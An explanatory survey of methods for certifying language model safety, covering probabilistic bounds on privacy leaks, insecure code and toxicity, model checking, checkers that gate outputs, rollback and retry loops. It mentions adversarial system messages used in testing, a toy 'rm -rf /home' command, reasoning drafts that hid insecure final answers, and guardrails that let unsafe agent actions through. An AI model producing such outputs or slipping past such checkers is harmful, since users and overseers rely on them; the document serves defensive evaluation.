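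Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request for a command to list all files in a directory. The oracle rejects any response that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or the path of the password file. The table shows every step of the search:

| Step | Text selected | Probability | What happens | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | extend | 0.00–1.00 |
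| 2 | ls | 0.60 | extend | 0.00–1.00 |
| 3 | ls -la | 0.36 | extend | 0.00–1.00 |
| 4 | ls -la, finished | 0.30 | satisfies | 0.30–1.00 |
| 5 | ls, finished | 0.18 | satisfies | 0.48–1.00 |
| 6 | echo | 0.15 | extend | 0.48–1.00 |
| 7 | rm | 0.12 | extend | 0.48–1.00 |
| 8 | echo ~ | 0.10 | extend | 0.48–1.00 |
| 9 | rm -rf | 0.10 | extend | 0.48–1.00 |
| 10 | echo ~, finished | 0.10 | satisfies | 0.58–1.00 |
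| 11 | rm -rf /home | 0.09 | extend | 0.58–1.00 |
| 12 | rm -rf /home, finished | 0.09 | violates | 0.58–0.91 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that the oracle has accepted. The upper bound adds the probability of all unresolved texts, since the oracle might accept every response that continues them. Any response the model can give is either on the frontier or continues an unresolved text there, so the true probability lies between the two bounds. A user can stop the search at any step and still have a sound interval.

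The search in this example stops because no unresolved text has a probability above 0.08, the tolerance set by the user. The eight texts that remain unresolved, such as "ls -R" and "cat", have a combined probability of 0.33. The oracle's rule excludes only dangerous commands, so it accepts "echo ~", even though that command prints the name of the home directory and lists no files.

The user also chooses a threshold, such as 0.9, for the minimum acceptable probability that a response satisfies the oracle. BEAVER certifies a prompt as safe if the lower bound reaches the threshold and as risky if the upper bound is below it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The toy prompt is undecided, because 0.9 lies between its bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. If BEAVER has confirmed good responses to another prompt with a total probability of 0.55 and bad ones with 0.25, the remaining 0.20 is unresolved and the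 interval is [0.55, 0.75]. The upper bound is already below 0.9, so BEAVER can certify this prompt as risky without resolving the rest.

BEAVER can sometimes reject a branch early. No continuation of "rm" or "chmod" can satisfy the toy oracle, so the verifier can immediately count both branches as violations. This saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83, which classifies the toy prompt as risky.

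With a real vocabulary, each forward pass would add tens of thousands of branches. BEAVER therefore keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens and adds the probability of the discarded ones to the upper bound. This widens the interval slightly but keeps it sound.

### Why the most likely text comes first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that builds such a tree one forward pass at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. If a verifier has not extended some unfinished text whose probability is above the tolerance, the tree still has an unresolved end at that text or at one of its beginnings. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so the probability of that end is also above the tolerance and the verifier has not finished. Every verifier must therefore extend all such texts. BEAVER extends them in order of probability and stops when none are left,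 so it makes no unnecessary passes.

Different texts of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1,000 of them can each have a probability above 0.001. For responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes to reach a tolerance of 0.001.

Reaching a tolerance and deciding whether a prompt is risky are slightly different goals, however. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried a rule that prioritizes branches near violations already found. It used 1.3 to 1.7 times as many passes, but certified one or two more prompts as risky in each of four tests.

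### What the tests found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

- **Privacy:** the model sees five names with their email addresses and has to give the address for a sixth name. A response of up to 16 tokens violates the oracle if it contains one of 3,294 real addresses from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company.
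- **Insecure code:** the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The oracle applies a set of pattern-matching rules to up to 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a sentence in up to 32 tokens. The oracle is a classifier called Detoxify.

Every prompt also included a system message designed to make the model misbehave. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left open at a threshold of 0.9:

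| Model | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxicity (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On code, 46% of the prompts remained undecided. Verification took about two minutes per prompt on each of these two tasks and 3.5 seconds per prompt on privacy. All five models were risky on about half the privacy prompts.

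Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and resolves the probability of each new one. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, and sampling needed 4.4 times as many forward passes. On code, BEAVER certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the verdicts were nearly identical, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

Part of the difference behind the figure of 7.6 probably comes from early rejection rather than from the order of the search. BEAVER can reject a whole branch as soon as its beginning is toxic. The sampling verifier could not, and resolving 32-token responses one at a time makes little progress because each usually has a tiny probability.

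Most testers would also use samples differently, by counting failures and calculating a confidence interval. The budget of 2,500 passes is enough for about 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 39 of them were toxic, the standard Clopper–Pearson method would put the failure rate between about 38% and 62% with 95% confidence, well above the 10% threshold for "risky". For prompts that fail so often, BEAVER's advantage over ordinary sampling is that its verdict doesn't carry a 5% chance of being wrong.

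### Rare failures

The comparison changes when failures are rare, because sampling then gives a much better upper bound on the failure rate, while a tree search can give a better lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling gives a lower bound of zero until it finds a failure. If 1,000 responses contain no failure, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.37%. BEAVER's tree search can prove that the failure rate is above zero as soon as it finds one bad response, however unlikely that response is. But its upper bound includes all unresolved probability, which was about 25% for Qwen3-4B on code.

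Nazeri and colleagues designed their own method to raise the lower bound. They compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless responses and use the difference to steer the search towards branches that look harmful. The activations may be a poor guide, but the result is still sound because the total probability of any set of confirmed failures is a valid lower bound. Most of the bounds they found were tiny, between about 10^−34 and 10^−6. At the largest of these, a user might have to ask the same question a million times to see a failure.

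A lower bound on the probability of failure can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own implementation of the method with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. With the same budget as BEAVER for each prompt, their implementation certified fewer prompts as risky in all four tests. For Gemma on toxicity, for example, it certified 20, compared with BEAVER's 47.

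A user who needs only an estimate, not a proven bound, can use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are more common and reweights the results to correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates from 1,000 such samples usually agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones.

### From one prompt to a distribution

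To get guarantees over a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues run BEAVER on a random sample and count the verdicts. On code, BEAVER certified 103 of 300 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 29.0% to 40.0% for the share of the whole distribution that BEAVER would certify as risky.

The lower figure is also a valid lower limit on the share of prompts that really are risky, since BEAVER never certifies a prompt as risky by mistake. The upper figure may be too low, because some of the 143 open prompts may be risky too. A valid upper limit comes from the 54 prompts that BEAVER certified as safe. By the same method, at least 13.8% of the distribution is safe, so the true risky share is between 29.0% and 86.2%. Resolving more of the open prompts would narrow this range much more than testing additional prompts.

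In the privacy test, at least 42% of the distribution was risky for every model. But Wadhwa and colleagues built these distributions by combining 32 to 50 requests per task with variations on a few adversarial system messages, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users' prompts are risky. A company that wanted a guarantee for its customers would have to draw the prompts from its own traffic.

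### A logic for statements about probability

An oracle gives one verdict on a whole response. Some requirements are easier to write as statements about what happens along the way, and PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, is a language for these. Its formulas refer to labels on the states of a Markov chain. Two of its operators are F, for "eventually", and G, for "always":

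| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≥0.9 [F corrected] | with probability at least 0.9, the system eventually reaches a state labelled "corrected" |
| P≥0.95 [G polite] | with probability at least 0.95, every state is labelled "polite" |
| P=? [F corrected] | calculate the probability of reaching a "corrected" state |

A model checker is a program that evaluates such formulas. On a tree, it works backwards from the leaves. For an "eventually" formula, a state with the right label has the value 1, and a leaf without it has the value 0. The value of every other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. The value at the root is the probability of reaching a state with the label. For example, if a state leads with probability 0.7 to a successor with value 0.9 and with probability 0.3 to one with value 0.2, its value is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

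Gross and colleagues built LLMChecker, which applies this method to language models. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level α, but never more than k tokens. In one test, they gave Gemma models the first words of Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita* and checked how closely the next five tokens matched the original. The probability of a close match was 33% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6% for the 2-billion-parameter one.

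These verdicts are exact only for the retained tokens. LLMChecker assigns the remaining probability to an end state that represents everything it did not explore, so a verdict of zero means only that no retained path has the property. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, show how much this can leave out. If the limit of k tokens never takes effect, the retained paths have a total probability of at least α^L after L tokens. LLMChecker's tests for gendered words used α = 0.8 and five tokens, which guarantees only 0.8⁵, or 33%. A test of readability used α = 0.6 and ten tokens, which guarantees only 0.6%, and the retained probability could be even lower because the tool kept at most three tokens per step. The result of zero for Llama 2 in that test therefore provides almost no evidence about the full model.

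In a small comparison by Gross and colleagues, Gemma 2B had a 0.5% probability of producing a male term in a two-token continuation when k was 32,000 and 0.4% when k was 9. The smaller tree therefore missed about a fifth of the probability.

### Turning a partial tree into a guarantee

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, solve this problem by including the unexplored probability in the result. Their method follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and diverts the rest. A path can end in success (a complete and well-formed output), or the search can abandon it for one of three reasons: its probability is too low, its format is invalid, or it is too long. For any property that only successful outputs can have, they prove that

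P_tree ≤ P_model ≤ P_tree + P_low + P_invalid + P_long

P_tree is the probability the model checker calculates on the explored tree, and P_model is the true probability for the full model. The lower bound holds because every retained path is a real path of the model with its original probability. The upper bound assumes that every abandoned path has the property. If no continuation can repair an invalid format, the P_invalid term can be dropped. BEAVER calculates its bounds the same way, but searches in order of probability instead of using a fixed cut-off. An optional refinement step further explores the most probable abandoned branches.

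They applied the method to a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. The input describes the part by six features, and the output lists operations such as milling and grinding. The developers had released versions trained on 1% to 70% of the 7,840 possible parts, and every version trained on at least 15% had 100% accuracy on the test set. Yet the average certified probability of a valid plan was 0.907 for the 15% version and 0.974 for the 70% version.

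Both figures can be right because the accuracy test used greedy decoding, while the certified probability applies to sampling. The remaining 9.3% is the probability of continuations that the search did not follow. Some or all of it may belong to valid plans, so it is not a failure rate. The theorem shows only that the true average for the 15% version is between 0.907 and 1.

The results for the order of operations distinguish the versions more clearly. A plan should begin with one shaping operation, followed by any material removal and then any finishing. Spieker and colleagues calculated the share of test parts for which a correct order had a certified probability of at least 0.9:

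| Share of parts used in training | Test accuracy | Parts certified at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last row covers all 2,744 test parts for that version, so the per-prompt guarantees together form an all-inputs guarantee for those parts. This works only because the set of inputs is small enough to list.

The method can also find the most probable violation. For the version trained on 1% of the parts, the most likely plan in the wrong order for one part began with grinding, a finishing step, and had a probability of 0.35%. For versions trained on 10% or more, the search found no plans in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues note that such plans could still exist on the paths the search abandoned.

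A second test used a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. The oracle was RDKit, a chemistry program that checks whether a string describes a possible molecule. The search found at least one valid molecule for 90 of the 200 prompts. For those 90 prompts, the completed strings had an average total probability of 0.248, and the valid strings among them had an average total of 0.084. Invalid strings therefore accounted for about 66% of the probability of the completed strings.

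This percentage describes the retained part of the tree, which for these prompts contained only a quarter of the probability. For the full model, the average probability of an output that is not a valid molecule could be between 16% and 92%. Even 16% is a serious failure rate, and a check only for complete strings would have missed it. The search found no valid molecule for the other 110 prompts.

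### Translating the three properties

None of these works applies its method to contradictory prompts, pairs of related questions or recovery from an error, so the translations that follow are proposals, not published results.

Verifying correct rejection requires an oracle that decides whether a response flags a conflict. For the contradictory prompt about the heights of Ann, Bo and Cy, a verifier would bound the probability that the model flags the contradiction. It would then bound the same probability for a version without the contradiction, where a flag is a mistake. A specification might require a lower bound of at least 0.95 on the first prompt and an upper bound of at most 0.02 on the second.

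A model can phrase a rejection in many ways, which makes the probability of failure harder to bound. Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on cases where a reasoning model had already decided to refuse a toxic request. It could certify the answer as safe in only 45 of 103 cases for one model and 1 of 301 for another, because the probability was spread over many differently worded refusals. A specification can avoid this by requiring every response to begin with either "CONFLICT" or "ANSWER". If each word is a single token and the oracle checks only that word, one forward pass gives the exact probability. But this format reminds the model to look for conflicts, and models do that much better when asked to than when they are just carrying out a task.

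Consistency involves two conversations, and *HyperPCTL* (2018) points out that PCTL can refer to only one path at a time. That paper extends the logic to several paths at once. For a statement and its negation, however, it is enough to compute an interval for each question and combine them. Let a be the probability of "yes" to the statement and b the probability of "yes" to its negation. If every answer is yes or no and the model samples each in a separate conversation, the probability of opposite answers is

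a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

Suppose a verifier has shown that a is in [0.80, 0.90] and b is in [0.05, 0.20]. In these ranges the formula rises with a and falls with b, so its lowest value is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68 and its highest is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. The model therefore gives opposite answers with probability between 0.68 and 0.86. If the model can also answer "I don't know", the verifier needs separate intervals for "no".

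Guarantees of this kind weaken quickly as the number of questions grows. To prove that one pair gets opposite answers with 99% probability, a verifier has to show that each answer has a probability of about 99.5%. With 100 such pairs, the guaranteed probability that none is contradictory is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

For recovery, the verifier starts from a text that already contains an error, such as a conversation in which the assistant has added up an invoice wrongly. The label "correct" can mean that the latest total in a finished reply is right. A suitable PCTL formula is then

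P≥0.9 [F P≥0.99 [G correct]]

This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the conversation reaches a point after which the total stays correct with probability at least 0.99. The inner condition rules out an assistant that corrects the total and then gets it wrong again. On a tree of limited depth, "always" means only "until the tree ends", so the formula expresses recovery within a deadline, not permanent recovery.

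Such a proof covers only one corrupted text, but convergence must hold from every allowed starting state. A tester could plant errors at random places in a set of conversations and verify each corrupted conversation, which would give a distributional guarantee about errors of that kind. If the user speaks again before the deadline, the verifier also has to insert the user's messages, and the guarantee then depends on those messages.

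### What limits the bounds

Length is the most serious limit. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most likely response of 32 tokens then has a probability of 3.4%, but the most likely one of 66 tokens has less than 0.1%. At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would never finish a response of that length, and the interval would stay close to [0, 1] unless the oracle could decide from the beginning of the text. A lower tolerance helps only slowly, as these results for Qwen3-4B show:

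| Tolerance | Forward passes, code | Unresolved probability, code | Forward passes, toxicity | Unresolved probability, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

This is a particular problem for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sample the reasoning and verify only the answer that follows. The bounds are then certain for each sampled piece of reasoning but statistical for the prompt as a whole. The method can also test whether the answer follows from the reasoning. When the code that a model drafted in its reasoning passed the oracle, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the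 insecure line, so a person who read only the reasoning would not have seen the problem.

These verifiers also need the model's next-token probabilities. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, and a company can get them for its own models, but customers who use a model through a company's servers generally cannot run the verifiers themselves.

The guarantee also applies only to the decoding settings that the verifier assumed. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B under different settings, the verdicts changed a great deal. (Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens that together reach probability p.)

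| Decoding | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxicity (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|
| temperature 1 | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 44 / 203 / 53 |
| temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
| greedy | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

This helps a company that controls its own settings, since the narrower distributions leave few prompts unresolved and take less computation to verify. It helps less with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can raise the temperature again.

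Two runs of BEAVER with identical settings gave different results for 3 to 6 of 300 prompts, because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time. BEAVER's bounds are sound for the probabilities it receives. If the deployed model computes slightly different ones, a verdict close to the threshold may not hold for that model.

Finally, every bound depends on the oracle. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised the score at which Detoxify counts a text as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318. Each verdict is sound for the definition of toxicity used, but none accounts for texts that Detoxify misjudges. Correct rejection would be harder to classify. An oracle for it would have to accept "These three statements can't all be true" and would need a rule for answers like "Ann is the tallest, although the comparisons seem a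 little odd".

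## Proving properties of the system around the model

A system can guarantee something about its output even if nobody can prove anything about the model inside it. Suppose a program holds back each response until a checker accepts it. If the checker is sound, every response that reaches a user meets the specification, regardless of the model's weights, the temperature or the prompt. The proof has to cover only the checker and the short program that calls it.

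*Position* (2026) argues for this design and calls the model the proposer and the checker the gatekeeper. It warns that the guarantee becomes probabilistic if the checker is itself a trained network. BarrierSteer's learned barriers have the same weakness. A logic solver can be sound, but it accepts only formulas, so something else has to translate the text into formulas.

### Checking claims against a store

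To stay consistent, the system can store the claims it has already made as formulas. When the model proposes a new claim, a solver tests whether the new claim and the stored claims can all be true together. If so, the system releases the claim and adds it to the store. If not, or if the solver runs out of time, the system blocks the claim. The store starts consistent and every step keeps it consistent, so the system never contradicts itself.

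All conversations can share one store. Once it contains "Ann is taller than Bo", "Bo is taller than Cy" and the usual rules for "taller than", the solver blocks "Cy is taller than Ann" even in a new conversation. Consistency across conversations is a hyperproperty of the model alone, but it is an ordinary safety property of this system, because a single run of the system includes every conversation. The system must check claims one at a time, or two conversations could add contradictory claims at the same moment.

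The store keeps whichever of two conflicting claims came first. If the model first claims that Paris is in Germany, the system will later block the true claim that Paris is in France. Developers can reduce this problem by filling the store with facts they have checked.

A claim can also be consistent with the store without following from it. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, in which Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie scores lower than Alice, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. A model concludes that Diana scores higher than Bob. The premises don't contradict this, so the store would accept it, but they don't establish which of the two scores higher. A stricter system would release a claim only if the solver could prove it from the store.

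Very few models reason carefully enough to pass a formal check at every step. When Cao and colleagues formally checked written reasoning, they disproved 39.3% of the steps in reasoning that reached the right answer and 52.4% in reasoning that reached a wrong one. Some of these failures may come from errors in translating the steps into formal statements. Cao and colleagues also trained a model to write formal checks as it reasons and to use the results. It solved 291 of 500 logic problems, compared with 219 for a model trained on ordinary reasoning.

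### Testing the input before the model answers

The system handles correct rejection by translating the premises of a prompt into logic and running a solver on them before the model answers. Unit propagation is enough if the premises are simple rules. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a similar method to audit written requirements. A language model turns each requirement into a formula, and the solver checks whether the requirement's condition can ever occur, whether anything could violate the requirement, and whether all the requirements can hold together.

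A solver can miss conflicts between conditional requirements. Suppose one rule requires a dialysis machine's pump to stop if the machine detects air, and another requires the pump to keep running in the same case. Both rules hold as long as the machine detects no air, so a solver that tests only whether they can hold together finds no conflict. The system also has to assume each condition in turn and test the rules again.

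An imperfect translation can still support a proof if its errors are in the right direction. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls a formula necessary if the original statement implies it, and sufficient if it implies the original statement. If every premise has a necessary translation and these translations conflict, the original text must conflict too. If every premise has a sufficient translation and these can all be true together, the text must be consistent. For example, the rule that anyone with a child has a dependent is stronger than the tax law it represents, so a conflict that relies on this rule doesn't prove that the original text conflicts. A system could translate each premise both ways, flag the prompt if the necessary translations conflict, pass it if the sufficient ones can all be true together, and otherwise ask the user what they meant.

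### How often translations are wrong

If a text is translated incorrectly into formal logic, a correct proof about the translation guarantees nothing about the text. Raza and Milic-Frayling argue in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* that no check on a translation from ordinary language can give a formal guarantee, because ordinary language is informal and often ambiguous. Researchers can only measure how often translations fail.

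Acar and Goldweber translated security rules at Amazon Web Services into formulas. One of their examples is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." This could mean that every request needs some valid credential, that both computers must present certificates, or that the request must also carry a signed token. A language model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from strictest to most lenient. Starting from the strict end, a language model judges at each step whether the extra cases allowed by the next candidate would still satisfy the rule. A wrong no makes the final formula stricter than necessary, which blocks some legitimate requests, but only a wrong yes can let violations through.

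Experts judged the results on 20 rules:

| How the system chose a formula | Formulas that would let a violation through |
|---|---|
| most common meaning among the candidates | 5 of 20 |
| a model picks the candidate most consistent with the rest | 2 of 20 |
| a model judges each candidate separately | 5 of 20 |
| step by step through the ordered candidates | 0 of 20 |

The method in the third row also rejected every candidate for another six rules. Zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%, and a larger test on 152 further rules did find failures. In that test, a language model flagged suspicious formulas, and people inspected only those. They confirmed that three were too weak, so the failure rate was at least 2%. Acar and Goldweber proved that their method is safe if the language model never wrongly answers yes, but these three cases show that it sometimes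 does.

Raza and Milic-Frayling test translations with examples. In a law school admissions puzzle, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model writes a formula for this rule, an example that should satisfy it (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that should violate it (both repair televisions). If the formula mistakenly requires only that there is *some* type of machine they don't both repair, the solver finds that it allows the second example, and the system tries to correct it. With GPT-4, translations passed all their tests on 21.7% to 75.2% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers based on these translations were right 94–100% of the time, and always right once errors in the benchmarks were corrected. But only 50 translations passed on the hardest benchmark, so the true error rate there could be as high as 7%.

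A third approach is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and report "soundness" above 99%. This is a measured success rate, not soundness in the strict sense. AWS sells automated reasoning checks as part of its Bedrock service and advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). According to AWS documentation, the checks return findings but do not block anything, so customers who want to block bad responses have to do so themselves.

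Agents can avoid part of the problem because a tool call is already structured data. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) converts each proposed action into a formula with a fixed dictionary, so the check uses no language model. Someone still has to write the rules that the solver applies to the action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that if a policy leaves out a necessary condition, enforcing it cannot recover its author's intent.

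### Rolling back to a saved state

For recovery, the system can save its state whenever a checker accepts it and return to the saved state when a later check fails. Unlike a self-stabilising system, it does not recover from every fault, because a fault could damage the saved copy or the checker. The saved state also has to include everything needed for recovery.

Deleting messages from the prompt or starting a new conversation does not undo an agent's actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a complete rollback also has to restore changed files, remove the abandoned messages from the session's history, reverse any writes to the agent's long-term memory, and clear leftover calculations from the server that runs the model.

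Rolling back the system cannot reverse a payment, and a poorly handled rollback can repeat it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that an agent restored to an earlier state may resend a request in slightly different words, which the receiving server treats as a new request. A security analysis it cites demonstrated double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding. To prevent this, the system needs a record of external actions that survives the rollback. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) presents an exact test of whether such a restoration is safe, but the test requires a complete record. It is safer to hold each external action in a queue until the checker has accepted it. Few systems have any of these mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

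Exact restoration also fails under greedy decoding, because the model makes the same mistake again. The next attempt needs either random sampling or new information. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment but keeps a memory of the failed attempts, which gives the next attempt new information.

### Retrying until a verifier accepts

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, try to prove how long such a loop takes when a language model writes software and a verifier checks it. Their Markov chain has four stages and a final state, "Verified", which it never leaves:

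1. The model writes code or a specification.
2. A compiler checks it for errors.
3. The system looks for loop invariants, conditions that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats.
4. A solver tries to prove the program correct.

Each attempt moves the process to the next stage with probability δ and leaves it in the same stage with probability 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that δ is above zero and never changes. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, and the whole process takes

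1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

With δ = 0.2, each stage takes five attempts on average and the whole process takes 20. If success probabilities differ between stages but none is below 0.2, the process takes at most 20 attempts on average. In both cases, it reaches "Verified" with probability 1.

Individual runs can take much longer than the average. The probability that a run is unfinished after k attempts equals the probability of at most three successes in k attempts. For δ = 0.2 and k = 47, it is about 0.9%. The paper bounds this probability by a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, which gives at most 0.06% here. This bound is wrong because it omits a factor that grows roughly as k³. Anyone who used it to set a time limit would expect far fewer timeouts than occur.

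Dantas and colleagues report that all of their 90,000 trials reached "Verified" and that the averages matched 4/δ. In these trials, a program drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without running a language model. All the trials together took about a tenth of a second. They therefore confirm the arithmetic but do not test the assumptions, and the paper leaves tests with real models to future work.

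The chain also never returns to an earlier stage. If the code from the first stage compiles but violates the specification, no number of attempts in the fourth stage can prove it correct. δ is zero for that program in that stage, and the loop never ends unless the system rewrites the code.

### When retries stop helping

An average success rate hides differences between tasks. Suppose δ is 0.39 for half of all tasks and 0.01 for the other half. The average δ is 0.2, which would give 20 attempts, but the two halves take about 10 and 400 attempts, an average of 205. If δ is zero for even one task in a thousand, the average number of attempts is infinite. The values of δ that Dantas and colleagues quote from earlier work, between 0.36 and 0.88, are success rates across whole benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to δ on the hardest tasks.

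Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, measured what happens with real models. Seven models wrote short Python programs under greedy decoding, and after each failure they received the error message and tried again, up to four times. The table shows what share of the remaining problems three of the models solved at each retry, calculated from Arimbur's results on 257 problems:

| Model | Retry 1 | Retry 2 | Retry 3 | Retry 4 | Never solved |
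|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 23% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 19% | 6% | 6.2% |

The last retries involve few problems (Gemini solved one of 17), but the success rate clearly falls. If Gemini had kept its initial success rate, only 0.6% of problems would have remained unsolved. Across the study, models also repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of errors in a program's logic.

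*Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) finds that the success rate falls exponentially with each attempt. If that pattern continued, the rates would have a finite sum, and some problems would remain unsolved however many attempts the model made. The rate may fall because the easy problems drop out first, or because a model gets stuck on its own earlier attempts. Dantas and colleagues suggest monitoring the success rate and, when it drops below 0.3, clearing the context or raising the temperature. This could help a model that is stuck, but not one that cannot solve the problem.

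A system can avoid depending on δ by limiting the number of attempts and then returning a fixed message, such as "I could not verify an answer." With a sound verifier and a time limit on each attempt, every user gets either a verified answer or this message by a known deadline. The value of δ affects only how often users get the message.

Retrying is dangerous if the verifier is unsound. Suppose a model always gets a certain question wrong and the verifier accepts 1% of its wrong answers. A loop with no retry limit will return a wrong answer with probability 1, after 100 attempts on average.

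Checkers tend to miss the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the effect for a model that is right half the time and checks that catch 70% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. If one wrong answer in ten fools every check, at least 9% of accepted answers from this model will be wrong, however many checks are used. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but also cites a study of 14 open models in which 64.5% of the models' own errors survived self-checking. Han recommends using checkers that fail in different ways, such as models from another family or conventional software.

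### What each system asks users to trust

Zhang and colleagues' runtime checker, RvLLM, looks for contradictions in a text. It can also use its expert-written rules to generate follow-up questions. If a model's output includes the claim that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, the rule for multiplying both sides by 10 implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM then queries the model about whether 151.2 is greater than 152, and a "no" reveals the contradiction.

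A researcher took three days to encode 31 of the 53 Singapore railway regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 models on 304 short scenarios, with each model also extracting the facts for RvLLM. The combined system reported a violation if either the model or RvLLM found one, so it could not catch fewer violations or raise fewer false alarms than the model alone. The share of violations caught rose by between 15.7 and 50.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, going from 37.0% to 87.2%, but the share of scenarios without violations that it correctly cleared fell from 100% to 82.6%. There were only 24 such scenarios, so this drop amounts to about four. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to mistakes in extracting the facts. The best combined system missed 6% of violations.

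*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches a proof to each response, which the proof checker Lean can verify without access to the model. One kind of certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into claims and classifies each document as supporting or contradicting each claim. Every claim then gets one of Belnap's four values, and the system blocks the answer if the weight of contradicted claims exceeds a threshold. This addresses cases such as a drug recommendation that scores 95% for support although the drug's label contradicts one of its claims. Lean proves that the system calculated the weights and applied the threshold correctly, but not that the model's classifications are right.

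Koomullil lists four components and one assumption that users have to trust. The components identify paraphrases, split answers into claims, label support and contradiction, and rate confidence in reasoning steps. The assumption is that test samples are independent and come from the same distribution. In a test with contradictions that Koomullil inserted, the system blocked all of them and 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch them all. Another kind of certificate covers the actions of agents. It stopped 67% of unsafe actions, short of Koomullil's target of 95%, and blocked none of the safe actions tested. A list of forbidden commands stopped 28% of unsafe actions. The unsafe actions that got through the certificate check had valid proofs because the written conditions did not exclude them.

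| System | What the check establishes | What users have to trust |
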